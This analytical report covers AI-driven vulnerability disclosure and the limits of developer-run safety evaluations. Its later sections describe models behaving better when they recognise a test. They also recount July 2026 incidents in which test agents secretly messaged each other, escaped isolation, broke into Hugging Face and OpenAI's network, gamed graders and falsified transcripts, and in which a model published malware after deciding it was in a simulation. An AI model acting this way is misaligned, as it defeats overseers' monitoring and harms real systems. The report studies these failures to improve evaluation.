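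A deadline puts pressure on maintainers only if they expect the finder to keep it, and Anthropic has often let its own deadlines pass without publishing. Garrity, in *Observations on Anthropic's Vulnerability Disclosure Ledger*, counted ten unpublished findings that were past the 90-day deadline in June 2026 and 168 more that would reach it within a month. In November Anthropic acknowledged that it still had overdue reports of serious flaws and gave the maintainers another 30 days. Zorz (2026), in *Anthropic vulnerability disclosure deadline drops to 30 days for serious bugs*, points out that the earlier deadline for these flaws, which has already passed, was three times as long.

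### The chance that someone else finds the flaw

Anthropic's main reason for the change is that when one model can find a flaw, another is increasingly likely to find it too. A ninety-day deadline made sense when a reported flaw would probably stay secret for months. The value of a shorter deadline depends on how quickly other models find the same flaws.

Suppose other people find half of all flaws again within *h* days, and that the rate stays constant. The chance that someone has rediscovered a given flaw after *t* days is then

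1 − 0.5<sup>*t*/*h*</sup>

The table gives the result for a slow rate and a fast one.

| Days since the report | Half found again within a year | Half found again within 60 days |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 5.5% | 29% |
| 45 | 8% | 41% |
| 90 | 16% | 65% |

At the slow rate, cutting the deadline from 90 days to 30 lowers the chance of rediscovery by about 10 percentage points. At the fast rate, it lowers the chance by 35 points, but almost a third of flaws are still rediscovered within a month. In its announcement, Anthropic says that rediscovery is becoming more common but gives no figure, so outsiders can't tell which column is closer to the truth. The formula also treats all flaws alike, but several people may find an easy flaw within days, while a hard one may stay hidden for years. Also, many people who rediscover a flaw are researchers who will report it.

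A shorter deadline does not by itself speed up repairs. Anthropic reported in May that maintainers took two weeks on average to patch a serious flaw that Mythos Preview had found, which is fast enough for either a 30-day or a 90-day deadline. The change matters for flaws that maintainers would have patched between day 30 and day 90. Users are safer if maintainers can now finish within 30 days, but if they can't, Anthropic will publish the flaw before users have a patch, and attackers will no longer need to rediscover it. Anthropic expects models to speed up repairs too, and it includes a patch with its reports where possible. Its case for 30 days depends heavily on that help being good enough for maintainers to meet the deadline.

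The deadline also starts only when Anthropic sends the report. If a candidate flaw waits 120 days for review and half of all flaws are found again within 60 days, someone else has a 75% chance of finding it before the maintainer hears of it. For many flaws, the wait for review may matter more than the deadline.

### What became of Glasswing's findings

Anthropic's figures for open-source software show how long that queue is. Anthropic (2026) publishes the number of findings at each stage on a dashboard. The next table compares the figures for November 2 with those Anthropic gave on May 22, about six weeks after it launched Project Glasswing. "Serious" means high or critical severity.

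| Stage | Serious only, May | All, May | All, November |
|---|---|---|---|
| Candidates | 6,202 | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reviewed | 1,752 | 1,900 | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real | 1,587 | 1,726 | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers | 530 | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | – | 1,451 | 3,635 |
| Patched | 75 | 97 | 629 |

Anthropic sends some findings to maintainers without review, often because the maintainers ask for them, so a row can include findings that are not in the row above. These unreviewed findings made up 1,129 of the reports in May and 3,225 in November. Reviewers had confirmed 6,009 findings by November, but maintainers had received only 1,862 reports of reviewed findings. Some of the other confirmed findings were duplicates or flaws that maintainers already knew about, but Anthropic says that many are real and still unreported because it lacks the capacity to report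 them.

The model also tends to overrate the severity of its findings. By May, reviewers had checked 1,752 of the candidates it had rated as serious and found that 91% were real but only 62% were serious.

Between May and November the number of candidates grew by about 91 a day, the number of reports by 21 and the number of patches by three. The true pace of reporting was somewhat higher, because Anthropic removed duplicates from its November total. Even so, the queue for review and reporting grew throughout the period. In June Garrity estimated that Anthropic, at its early pace, would need 2.4 years to report all the candidates it had then.

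Anthropic said in May that there were few patches because most reports were recent, some maintainers repaired flaws without announcing it, and maintainers already had too much work. The first reason explained less by November. The share of reported flaws with a patch had doubled from 6% to 12%, but the share that maintainers had acknowledged had fallen from 91% to 71%. That fall is consistent with reports arriving faster than maintainers could read them.

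These figures leave out the more than ten thousand serious flaws that Glasswing's partners found in their own products, and no public ledger tracks how many of those the partners have repaired. The few published results suggest that companies repair their own code faster than volunteers do. Mozilla fixed 271 vulnerabilities that it found in one version of Firefox while testing Mythos Preview. Customers of Claude Security, a scanning product, used a weaker Claude model to patch more than 2,100 vulnerabilities in three weeks. Anthropic has also fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its own systems, a figure that EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026) separates from the open-source count. The dashboard is therefore good evidence about disclosure to open-source projects but weak evidence of Glasswing's total effect on security.

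### VulnCheck's criticism

VulnCheck, which sells vulnerability data and employs Garrity, gives the harshest reading of these figures. Its *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) compares 37,966 findings with 217 fixes, a fix rate of 0.6%, and calls this "a staggering failure".

Both numbers are real, but the ratio of fixes to candidates is a poor measure of whether disclosure works, because maintainers cannot act on a flaw that nobody has told them about. Anthropic had reported only 5,087 findings, about 13% of the number of candidates. The 217 fixes would be 4.3% of the reported findings.

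The number of fixes is also too low. Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, compared VulnCheck's figures with Anthropic's and found that 217 is the number of ledger entries with the status "fixed". Anthropic's dashboard counts 629 reported flaws for which maintainers have released a patch, whether or not they answered the report. Part of the gap may arise because Anthropic hides the details of a flaw until its disclosure window closes, but its published definitions do not fully explain the difference. VulnCheck's own research also suggests a number higher than 217, since it found 442 entries crediting Anthropic in the CVE list, the main public catalog of vulnerabilities. The best available repair rate is therefore 629 out of 5,087, or 12%. This is about twenty times VulnCheck's rate, but seven of every eight reported flaws still have no known patch.

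Some of VulnCheck's other figures do not mean what the article takes them to mean:

- It describes 7,349 findings as "made public". These are ledger entries, and many consist of little more than a hash.
- It treats a jump in duplicates, from two to more than 1,600, as a sign that others are finding the flaws first. Anthropic uses "duplicate" in the ledger for two of its own findings that turn out to be the same bug. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Dashboard Lists 37,966 Vulnerability Candidates, 6,009 Confirmed Valid* (2026) adds that the earlier ledger used a different label, so the two counts are not comparable.
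- It notes that attackers have used only two of the 442 cataloged flaws. This may mean that the flaws were not very dangerous, but it is also what successful disclosure would look like.

VulnCheck has a stronger case when it questions Anthropic's statement that 94.2% of reviewed findings were real. Reviewers had seen only 17% of the candidates, and Anthropic gives priority to those that look most serious, so the rest may contain more errors. The rate measures how often the model is right about code. It also counts duplicates and real bugs that maintainers will probably never fix, so maintainers can't use it to judge how often a report is worth reading.

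### Overloaded maintainers and the opt-in scanner

Open-source maintainers were already receiving many AI-written vulnerability reports before Anthropic began sending its own. Axios' *AI agents spam the volunteers securing open-source software* (2026) described a flood of them in March, many vague or wrong. Better models have improved the quality. The Apache Software Foundation, in *Security scanning at Foundation scale*, found Mythos-based scans of two of its projects specific and well reasoned. But even good reports take time to handle, and some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down so they could finish their patches. Anthropic now tries to agree on a pace with a project's maintainers before sending them a large batch of reports.

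On October 8, 2026, Anthropic opened a faster route for disclosing flaws with OSS Scanner, which periodically checks an open-source project's code for free (*Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software*, 2026). The project's core maintainers must enroll it, and they then receive the model's reports without prior human review. According to Anthropic's *OSS Scanner*, the service is for established projects with many users or a critical role in security, and for those that already keep up with verified reports of serious flaws.

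With the scanner, findings no longer have to wait for Anthropic's reviewers, but maintainers have to check them instead. According to VulnCheck, the maintainers of the data-transfer program curl had judged 25 of 34 published reports, rejecting 19 as not being vulnerabilities and rating the other six as low severity. Cornelißen could not check these figures, which come from a LinkedIn post by curl's lead developer, Daniel Stenberg. They are consistent with Stenberg's account from May, when hours of checking reduced five supposedly confirmed Mythos findings to one minor flaw. Curl is an unusually well-examined program, so other projects may get more out of a scan. Since October 26, curl has required low- and medium-severity flaws to be reported in public posts rather than privately.

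Consent makes the scanner fairer than unrequested bulk reports, since each project can decide whether it has the time. Consent does less for the projects that need help most, those with many users and one tired volunteer. Cornelißen runs a much smaller scanning service that checks every finding before reporting it, and maintainers have fixed 80% of its 120 reports. The smaller service has an advantage because its 15 projects are easier to look after than the scanner's 680, but the comparison supports the view that checking findings carefully before reporting them leads to more repairs per report.

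Money can buy some of this checking. In March 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and other technology companies gave $12.5 million in grants to help maintainers sort incoming reports and fix the flaws, according to the Atlantic Council. In August, Anthropic added $35 million in credits for open-source security, according to The Next Web (2026). Credits pay for the use of AI models, which can write patches, but they are less useful to a project that has nobody to review those patches.

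### The PHP leak of October 2026

Coordination becomes harder when many parties must keep the same secret. In 2024, an outside audit of PHP, a programming language that runs on roughly 70% of websites, found one of two flaws later known together as PHP2Shell. PHP's security team decides by consensus and could not agree on a repair, since every option risked breaking or slowing existing websites. Work on the flaw stalled for months because nobody knew then how an attacker could use it to take over a server. Constantin (2026) reports in *A structural failure* that the PHP Foundation, which funds the language's development, has since asked the companies that depend on PHP to pay for its security.

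*PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August* (Greig, 2026) describes how a researcher at the security firm Calif reported both flaws on August 11, 2026, after AI tools had made their full impact clear. OpenAI and the security firms Wiz and Trail of Bits found the same flaws in their own audits. This strongly supports Anthropic's point about rediscovery, although people search for flaws in such an important program far more than in most.

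The Foundation then made the repair its top priority and gave the patch to software distributors in advance so that everyone could update at once. Two days before the release, rumors appeared on social media. Calif published a demonstration video by mistake, and copies circulated after it deleted the original. Early on October 21, the distributor Chainguard released the patch to its own users before the agreed time. Attackers could then study the patch to work out the flaw before other users had received it. The Foundation published the patches later that day, a day earlier than planned.

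Chainguard's chief executive, Dan Lorenc, replied that reports of attacks had justified the early release. *Chainguard Broke the php2shell Embargo* (Barnes, 2026) disputes those reports, though InfoQ's *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack* (2026) says that Amazon recorded an attempted attack four days before the patches came out. But even real attacks would have been a reason to bring the release forward for everyone. By acting alone, Chainguard protected its own customers and put all other PHP users at greater risk.

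Whittaker (2026), in *PHP had a rough week for security*, concludes that defenders largely averted a wave of mass hacking. But Arghire (2026), in *PHP Patches Seven Critical RCE Vulnerabilities*, reports that a further release in November had to correct an incomplete fix for PHP2Shell. The security company Cisco Talos estimated that about half of the vulnerable systems might never be patched, partly because PHP no longer fixes its older versions.

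The case also tests Anthropic's new deadline. PHP took 71 days to release a patch after Calif's report, even with its whole security team working on it. Ninety days would have been enough. A 30-day deadline would have expired on September 10, and a 14-day extension on September 24, almost four weeks before the patch. Anthropic could have used its exception for unusually complex repairs, and probably would have. But the hardest flaws to repair are often in the software that most people depend on, so for the flaws that could do the most harm, the exceptions may matter more than the deadline.

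### Cryptographic weaknesses reported to the government first

In the second case, Anthropic (2026) published a joint statement with OpenAI on December 5, 2026 about weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. Researchers at the two companies had found them separately while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics, so no maintainer can remove them by patching a program. Users have to switch to algorithms that the weaknesses do not affect, in this case the newer US standards designed to withstand quantum computers.

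Both companies told the US government first and consulted it on what to disclose and when. They have not named any algorithm and are withholding their methods and the dates of discovery. Their outbound policies were not written for this situation, because they deal with flaws in particular software. Under Anthropic's policy, though, the company will try to inform all affected parties before publication when a problem affects many projects at once. Here that would mean telling most of the internet, which would soon make the information public.

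There is a good case for this secrecy, because a large organization can take years to change its cryptography, and a published attack would leave it with no defense until it did. The companies say there is no immediate threat to the public. They have also moved up their own switch to the new standards, from several years away to the first half of 2027.

Secrecy helps only until someone else makes the same discovery, and two laboratories have already made it within months of each other. By the formula above, the chance that another party finds the weaknesses before the end of June 2027 is about a third if half of such discoveries recur within a year, and 91% if half recur within 60 days. Mathematical weaknesses may be much harder to find than software bugs, in which case both figures are too high. But the companies stress that laboratories outside the United States are also doing this research.

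The first announcements were also confusing. On December 2, three federal agencies, including the National Security Agency, said there was no immediate and widespread threat. The same day, the NSA alone called the discoveries "a significant threat" to systems that protect sensitive information, according to The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026). *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) reports that a week of conflicting warnings rattled markets before the companies and the government coordinated their statements. A joint statement on the first day could have prevented much of this without revealing anything more.

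Unlike ordinary disclosure, telling one government first also raises the question of whether it will use the weakness to spy. The NSA protects American networks and intercepts foreign communications, and an unpublished weakness can help with both. Banks, hospitals and other governments have to plan an expensive change without knowing which of their systems are at risk, and the companies have set no date for telling them.

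## Evaluations that developers choose, run and report themselves

Readers of a system card usually can't reproduce a developer's safety evaluation the way a software maintainer can reproduce a reported flaw, because the developer keeps the unprotected model, the test questions and the raw results private. The developer also decides which tests to run and which results to publish, and these decisions affect how much a good result should reassure anyone.

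### One evaluation from threat model to published text

Anthropic's September 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 reports whether the underlying model could help people develop new kinds of chemical or biological weapons, a threshold Anthropic calls CB-2. Anthropic already treats its recent models as having reached a lower threshold, CB-1, which concerns giving people with basic training help with known weapons.

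The threat model for CB-2 is a well-funded team that lacks one of the few world-leading specialists able to design such a weapon. A model crosses the threshold if it can "functionally substitute" for that specialist, from design to deployment. The definition contains no number, so Anthropic's staff have to judge whether the evidence meets it. Anthropic can also change the definition, and its August *Risk Report* (2026) lists a new threshold for novel weapons among the changes since the previous report.

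Testing this ability directly would require designing a weapon, so Anthropic uses substitute tests. The company Dyno Therapeutics supplied two automated ones. In one, the model receives RNA sequences with measured scores for an unnamed property. It must predict the scores of other sequences and design new ones that score highly. Dyno had already given this test to 57 people. In the other, the model predicts which of 1,000 altered shells of a harmless virus will assemble correctly. Dyno has never published the data, so the model cannot have memorized the answers.

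Anthropic also had experts try to plan attacks with the model's help and rate its contribution from 0, for nothing beyond textbooks, to 4, for the rare insights of a world-leading expert. In another exercise, five biologists each worked with an AI specialist for 16 hours on a plan to protect crops from an engineered fungus. Two of the biologists specialized in plant disease and three were general microbiologists. If the generalists did as well as the plant disease specialists, that would suggest the model had made up for their missing expertise.

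Elicitation is testers' effort to bring out a model's full ability. In the RNA test, Anthropic gave the model a powerful processor, two hours of tool use and one million tokens, and ran it eight times. The human participants were told to spend no more than two to three hours. In a second version of the test, the model had 24 hours, two million tokens and reports on eight attempts by an older model.

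The results were mixed. Anthropic set two thresholds for the RNA test, the 75th percentile of the human participants and the best participant's score. On average the model passed the first threshold, and one of its eight attempts beat the best participant at prediction. It also passed the threshold for the virus test. The biology experts gave it a median rating of 2. Two chemists found it about as useful as a knowledgeable expert, while a third gave it 0. In the crop exercise, the specialist teams scored slightly higher, but the graders could not reliably tell the two kinds of team apart.

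Anthropic concluded that the model does not cross the threshold. It gave more weight to the weaknesses testers reported, such as a lack of original ideas, overoptimistic plans and mistakes that only an expert would catch. It still applied the stricter biology safeguards it had introduced with Mythos 5. Because those safeguards did not depend on the classification, a wrong classification would do less damage.

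*Review of the CB risk determination*, an outside analysis, agrees that the model probably falls short of CB-2 but objects that the decision depends on the opinions of perhaps fewer than ten experts. It also estimates that people had two to ten times the model's resources in the RNA test, since a million tokens cost only $50. The second version of the test partly addresses the objection about resources. But the model did better on every measure in that version, which suggests that the main version may have understated its ability. The reports on earlier attempts could also explain the improvement.

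The crop exercise is the hardest result to reconcile with Anthropic's conclusion because it comes closest to measuring whether a model can replace a specialist. Anthropic accepts that the generalists largely overcame their lack of expertise. But the generalists wrote a plan to protect plants, nobody tested that plan in a laboratory, and a weapons program would have to get many more steps right.

The table lists the points at which Anthropic had a choice.

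| Choice | What Anthropic did | Why it matters |
|---|---|---|
| Hazards | Considered only weapons that could cause a catastrophe | Smaller attacks fall outside the threshold |
| Threshold | Required the model to replace a world-leading specialist | A model that greatly speeds up ordinary experts may not cross it |
| Tests | Used harmless substitutes for weapons work | Success may not carry over to a weapons program, and neither may failure |
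| Model version | Gave most human testers an earlier version trained without refusals | A version that refuses requests can look less capable than it is |
| Effort | Allowed one million tokens in the main RNA test | A larger budget might raise the score |
| Wording | Wrote that the model "does not cross" the threshold | "We cannot rule it out" would express more doubt about the same evidence |
| Omissions | Plans to drop a DNA test whose scores it no longer trusts | Readers lose a comparison with older models |

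Most of these choices are defensible, and Anthropic explains many of them, but its explanations are not always consistent. Anthropic writes in its summary of the results that all the evaluations used the final version of the model, but its detailed account describes experts using an earlier one. Anthropic suspects that the earlier version had more pronounced weaknesses, and says that this modestly reduces its confidence in the conclusion.

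Developers may also change a system card after publishing it. Two days after the June release, Anthropic corrected figures in its *System Card* (2026) that had attributed Fable 5's results to Mythos. OpenAI updated some of its alignment evaluations for GPT-6 Astra almost three weeks after release and added the new results in an appendix. Both companies recorded the changes, so readers can find them, but anyone citing a system card needs to give the version's date.

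### When a model does cross a threshold

OpenAI's framework has two levels for hacking ability, High and Critical. OpenAI classes a model as Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in "many hardened real-world critical systems" without human help, or if it can invent and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets when given only a general goal. Like Anthropic's definition, this one leaves a lot to judgment, since OpenAI has to decide how many systems count as "many".

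In August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical ability in a new model. It had rated earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, no higher than High. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), which accompanied the release of GPT-6 Astra on September 3, confirmed that Astra meets the Critical threshold. OpenAI had significantly strengthened its protections against harmful hacking in response.

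OpenAI deserves credit for announcing its doubts before the launch, but it released the model to the public within weeks. As with the early warnings of 2025, the threshold led to stronger safeguards but did not stop the release, even though Critical is the higher of the two levels. Whether the release was reasonable depends on how well the safeguards work, which OpenAI also assessed itself.

### How selection weakens good results

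A developer can mislead readers without publishing a single false number. Suppose a model is risky, but safety tests are noisy, so it passes any one of them with probability 0.4. The developer runs five independent tests. The chance that the model passes at least one is

1 − 0.6<sup>5</sup> ≈ 0.92

The chance that it passes all five is

0.4<sup>5</sup> ≈ 0.01

A developer that reports only the most favorable of five test results will almost always be able to report a pass, but if it has to report all five, a risky model will almost always have at least one failure.

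The effect on a reader's judgment also depends on how safe models perform. Suppose a safe model passes each test with probability 0.9, and before seeing any results the reader thinks the model being tested is as likely to be risky as safe.

| What the reader learns | Chance that the model is risky |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 50% |
| It passed one test that the developer named beforehand | 31% |
| It passed at least one of five tests | 48% |
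| It passed all five tests | 2% |

Readers learn almost nothing from a single pass that a developer has picked out of five tests. Demanding five passes would be too strict, because 41% of safe models would fail at least one test. It is better for the developer to publish every result and for readers to weigh them together. Five passes count as five separate pieces of evidence only if the tests are independent. If testers gave the model too few tokens in every test, an unsafe model could pass all five for that reason alone.

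Even honest developers can end up selecting for reassuring results. A team that gets an alarming result may look for a bug in the test, find one and run the test again, but see no reason to look after a reassuring result. Small technical changes can also alter a comparison. Anthropic recently updated a virology quiz so that newer models could use their full reasoning. Opus 5's score fell from 0.59 to 0.55 and Mythos 5's rose from 0.56 to 0.59, which reversed their order. This did not affect Anthropic's conclusion, because both models scored far above the experts' average of 0.22 on both versions.

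Scoring rules can matter much more than that. In June 2026, METR estimated the length of task that GPT-5.6 Sol could complete, measured by the time a skilled person would need. According to the technology news site eWeek (2026), the estimate was 11.3 hours if attempts that involved cheating counted as failures and more than 270 hours if they counted as successes. The higher figure is beyond the range in which METR considers its test reliable. METR published both figures. A developer that published only one could have made the same model look fairly limited or extremely capable.

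### What readers can infer from silence

Companies might reveal bad news even if no law requires it. *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) and *Good News and Bad News* (Milgrom, 1981) show why. Suppose every developer has tested its model on a safety scale from 0 to 100, with all scores equally likely. Developers can keep their scores secret but cannot lie about them.

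If all developers stayed silent, customers would expect an average score of 50. Every developer with a higher score would gain by publishing it. Customers would then conclude that the silent developers had scores below 50, with an average of 25, so those with scores above 25 would publish too. This continues until only the developers with the very worst scores have nothing to gain from publishing. Customers should therefore treat silence as a sign of a bad score.

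*Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (Dye, 1985) shows that the argument fails if outsiders cannot tell whether a company has anything to disclose. Suppose only half of developers have run the test, and the rest cannot prove that they haven't. A developer with a bad score can then withhold it and appear not to have run the test.

Let *x* be the score at which a developer is indifferent between publishing and staying silent. If it publishes, customers credit it with *x*. If it stays silent, they credit it with the average for all silent developers. This group contains the half that ran no test, with an average of 50, and those that tested and scored below *x*, with an average of *x*/2. The two options are equally good when

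*x* = (0.5 × 50 + 0.5 × (*x*/100) × (*x*/2)) / (0.5 + 0.5 × (*x*/100))

This simplifies to *x*<sup>2</sup> + 200*x* − 10,000 = 0, which gives *x* ≈ 41.

Developers that scored below about 41 therefore publish nothing. About 71% of all developers publish nothing, and 29% of those are hiding a low score. Customers assume a score of 41 for every developer that publishes nothing, but those hiding a score average only 21.

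Developers have less incentive to hide their scores as testing becomes more common. If 90% of developers have run the test, only those that scored below 24 hide their results, and if 99% have run it, only those that scored below 9 do. Requiring every developer to say which tests it has run could therefore lead to the publication of most bad results, even without a requirement to publish scores.

Dye's assumption fits system cards well. Anthropic says it may skip laborious studies, such as trials that compare people working with and without the model, for models that do not push the frontier. This is a sensible use of its staff, but it means a missing result may have an innocent explanation. Developers can also explain a missing result by saying that it would help attackers. Disclosure models like Dye's leave out the possibility that customers may not notice a missing score, and that a developer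 that has run five tests can mislead them by publishing only one score, even if it is true.

### Models that recognize a test

Even a complete report is of limited use if the model behaves differently when nobody is testing it. Researchers use the term "evaluation awareness" for a model's ability to recognize that it is being tested.

A test of ability can become invalid if the model recognizes it. BrowseComp measures how well a model finds obscure information on the web. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) describes cases in which the model worked out which test it was taking and decrypted the answers. A correct answer obtained this way shows some ability, but it doesn't measure how well the model searches.

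The danger with tests of behavior is that a model acts better during them than it otherwise would. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, November 2026) describes an experiment with a task that gives a model an obvious opportunity to cheat. Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of attempts, but in only 7% when the prompt began with a line saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behavior. The same line barely affected Fable 5.1, which cheated in 57% of attempts without it and 53% with it.

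The researcher did this work in a couple of days, on one artificial task with one added sentence, and calls it very tentative. But peralice also found that Fable 5.2 almost never cheated in most parts of a benchmark full of such traps, yet exploited weaknesses in an ordinary programming task. Someone who saw only the benchmark results might have concluded that the model had almost stopped cheating.

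In its own audits, Anthropic uses tools that read the model's internal states to check whether awareness of a test influenced a substantive choice. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, reports that this happened in 43% of audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, compared with 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. Anthropic deserves credit for publishing these figures, since they weaken its own evidence. But cheema objects that the system card gives little or no estimate of how the awareness changed the model's behavior. The 43% could consist mostly of harmless choices, or it could include many cases in which the model would have acted badly outside a test. Anthropic could find out more by suppressing the model's awareness, or by making the tests more realistic, and measuring how its behavior changes.

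### The July 2026 incidents

An incident that came to light in July 2026 showed that evaluations can also cause harm. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes a test of several models on ExploitGym, a set of hacking tasks. OpenAI ran the models with fewer safeguards than its products have, to measure their full ability. The agents were supposed to work separately and without internet access, but they found ways to exchange messages and get online. They then broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and later took control of part of OpenAI's own research network.

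The tests contributed to this. None of OpenAI's models had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and some may have been impossible. They made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed in their messages. They also distort the score, because even a perfect model cannot get more than 78% if all 198 are impossible. Many agents had already found the right answers by cheating, but they kept going because they wrongly expected the grader to check their methods.

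Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI learned of the Hugging Face breach only a week later. The company had software that checks its models' written reasoning for signs of misconduct, but did not use it on these evaluations. OpenAI estimates that the current version of this software would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. Staff had also noticed agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet in late May, but the people who handled a related security incident in early July did not understand how serious this was.

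OpenAI let two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organization, spend six days on its premises investigating the agents' behavior. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 1,200 agents had used the message board and about 700 had joined the attack. OpenAI had attributed the attack mainly to agents looking for solutions online, but the researchers concluded that the agents seemed more interested in how the grader worked than in stealing answers.

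They also found that agents had falsified small parts of about 7% of the transcripts examined, so that a transcript showed a different command from the one that had run. Evaluators rely on transcripts to find out what a model did, so this threatens other tests too. OpenAI set the dates the investigation covered, which excluded the later attack on its own network, and could remove non-public information from the report. Wijk and colleagues say that OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions except where the report notes it.

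OpenAI's announcement led Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own evaluation runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Claude models had broken into three organizations' real systems in six of those runs. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but they had access because of a misunderstanding with Irregular, the company that provided the test environment. The earliest cases dated from April, so Anthropic had held evidence of them for about three months without noticing.

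The three models involved reacted differently to signs that their targets were real. Opus 4.7 carried on. Mythos 5 noted that publishing a malicious software package would be wrong on the real internet, then persuaded itself that it was in a simulation and published the package, which ran on 15 real systems. A newer research model stopped when it realized that its target was real. Anthropic warns against drawing firm conclusions from so few cases. Evaluation awareness usually raises the worry that models will behave too well in tests, but in these cases the belief that they were in a test led models to do real damage.

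Anthropic's interpretation changed within a month. In July it called the incidents closer to an operational failure than a failure of alignment. By the end of August, in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), it also blamed two faults in the models: motivated reasoning and a willingness to cause harm in pursuit of a narrow task. Anthropic had read the transcripts more closely by then, so the change may simply reflect better evidence. But someone who read only the July account would have formed a milder view of the models.

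Both companies changed how they test. OpenAI now requires monitoring of written reasoning in all training and evaluations that involve tools and models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. Staff are expected to stop the activity after an alert of the most serious kind unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. OpenAI also paused part of its training of new models, and in late August its largest planned run was still on hold. The pause was a far greater sacrifice than adding a filter, though OpenAI paused in response to an accident rather than a test score.

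Anthropic paused its outside hacking evaluations and resumed them under new rules. Under these rules, evaluators should check before each evaluation that the environment is sealed, confirm that the tasks have solutions, and monitor the model as it works. They should also tell the model "You should not access the internet" instead of "You do not have internet access", because the second sentence may be false. These rules make tests safer, and some also make the results more accurate. For example, removing tasks that nobody could solve keeps them from lowering a model's score.

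### Reporting standards and tests declared in advance

One remedy is to standardize what developers report. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) proposes a standard for reporting chemical and biological evaluations, written in consultation with 23 experts from governments, companies and other organizations. Developers would describe what each test measures, how they ran it and how the result influenced their decision. Such details help critics. For example, the outside reviewers of Mythos 5.1 could question the one-million-token budget only because Anthropic had published it.

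Medicine has more experience with reporting standards. In a Cochrane review of CONSORT, a standard for reporting clinical trials, Turner and colleagues (2012) found that journals that endorsed it tended to publish more complete reports, though many reports still left out important details. A reporting standard also does little about tests that a developer never mentions.

Declaring tests in advance deals with this more directly. Before testing begins, a developer would publish the hazards it plans to test for and the tests, model version, budget and thresholds it plans to use. Afterwards, it would report every result. Readers would know which results to expect, so a missing one would look suspicious. In terms of Dye's model, the developer would find it much harder to hide a bad score by letting readers assume it never ran the test.

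The best-known evidence for this also comes from medicine. *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased over Time* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) examined 55 large trials of treatments and supplements for heart disease. Seventeen of the 30 trials published before 2000 (57%) found a significant benefit on their main outcome, compared with two of the 25 published later (8%). Around 2000, researchers began to register their main outcome publicly before the trial. Twelve of the 25 later trials found a benefit on another outcome related to heart disease, which researchers without a registered plan could have presented as the main result.

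A before-and-after comparison can't prove that registration caused the change. Ordinary care for heart disease also improved over these decades, which made it harder for a new treatment to improve on it. Still, the drop is large, and the twelve trials show how much freedom researchers would have had without registration.

Registration also works poorly if nobody checks it. *COMPare* (Goldacre and colleagues, 2019) compared 67 trials in five leading medical journals with their registered plans. Only nine had reported their outcomes correctly. The others had left out planned outcomes or added new ones without saying so. An AI developer could do the same, so someone outside the company would have to compare the system card with the declaration. Developers would also need permission to amend their plans, provided they give a date and a reason, because a test may turn out to be broken.

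### The case for letting developers choose

Developers know their models better than anyone else. They have versions without safeguards, can examine the models' internal states and know which technical problems lower their scores. Anthropic says that drawing out a model's full scientific ability is difficult and error-prone even for experienced researchers. An outside body with less access could easily run a weaker test and wrongly conclude that a model was safe.

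Developers can also replace tests quickly. Anthropic released versions of Mythos for wider use in June, September and November 2026. When the original measures in the RNA test no longer showed clear differences between recent models, Anthropic added two new ones. If a law had fixed the measures, the company might have had to keep reporting results of little use to readers. This freedom only helps if developers use it, and the outside review of Mythos 5.1 found that Anthropic had introduced no new automated test for CB-2 since May.

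Some tests also have to stay secret. A detailed biological test could guide an attacker, and a published test soon stops measuring what it was designed to measure. ExploitGym's paper and code were public, for example, and agents used them to work out the answers. Dyno's tests avoid this problem because their data have never been public.

These are good reasons to let developers design their tests, but not to let them choose which results to report after seeing them. A company could also commit to a test plan in advance while keeping it secret, by publishing a hash of the plan before testing starts. Anthropic already publishes hashes for software flaws that it cannot yet describe. An outside assessor with confidential access to the plan could later confirm that the company had not changed it. The assessor would also need to see the company's records, because the hash would not show whether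 it had run other tests.

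## How outsiders check developers, and what they have found

Few outsiders have enough access to compare a system card with a developer's secret test plan. Outsiders check developers in four main ways, and those who see more are usually less free to publish.

| Form of check | What the checker sees | What the checker may publish |
|---|---|---|
| Scorecard | Public documents, and sometimes the company's answers to a questionnaire | Anything |
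| Test under contract | A model shortly before release | Often only what the developer approves |
| Review of a risk report | The developer's written argument that risk is low, with some unpublished evidence | Conclusions, if the developer does not veto or redact them |
| Embedded assessment | Much of what employees see, including models still in training | Conclusions, with confidential evidence removed |

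### Scores from public documents

Jennifer Wang, Kayla Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored the sixteen companies that had signed the 2023 commitments by 2024. They turned the eight promises into a detailed rubric and gave credit only for what companies had disclosed publicly. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, but the average was a little over half. Companies did worst on their promise to protect model weights from theft, averaging 17%, with eleven of the sixteen scoring zero.

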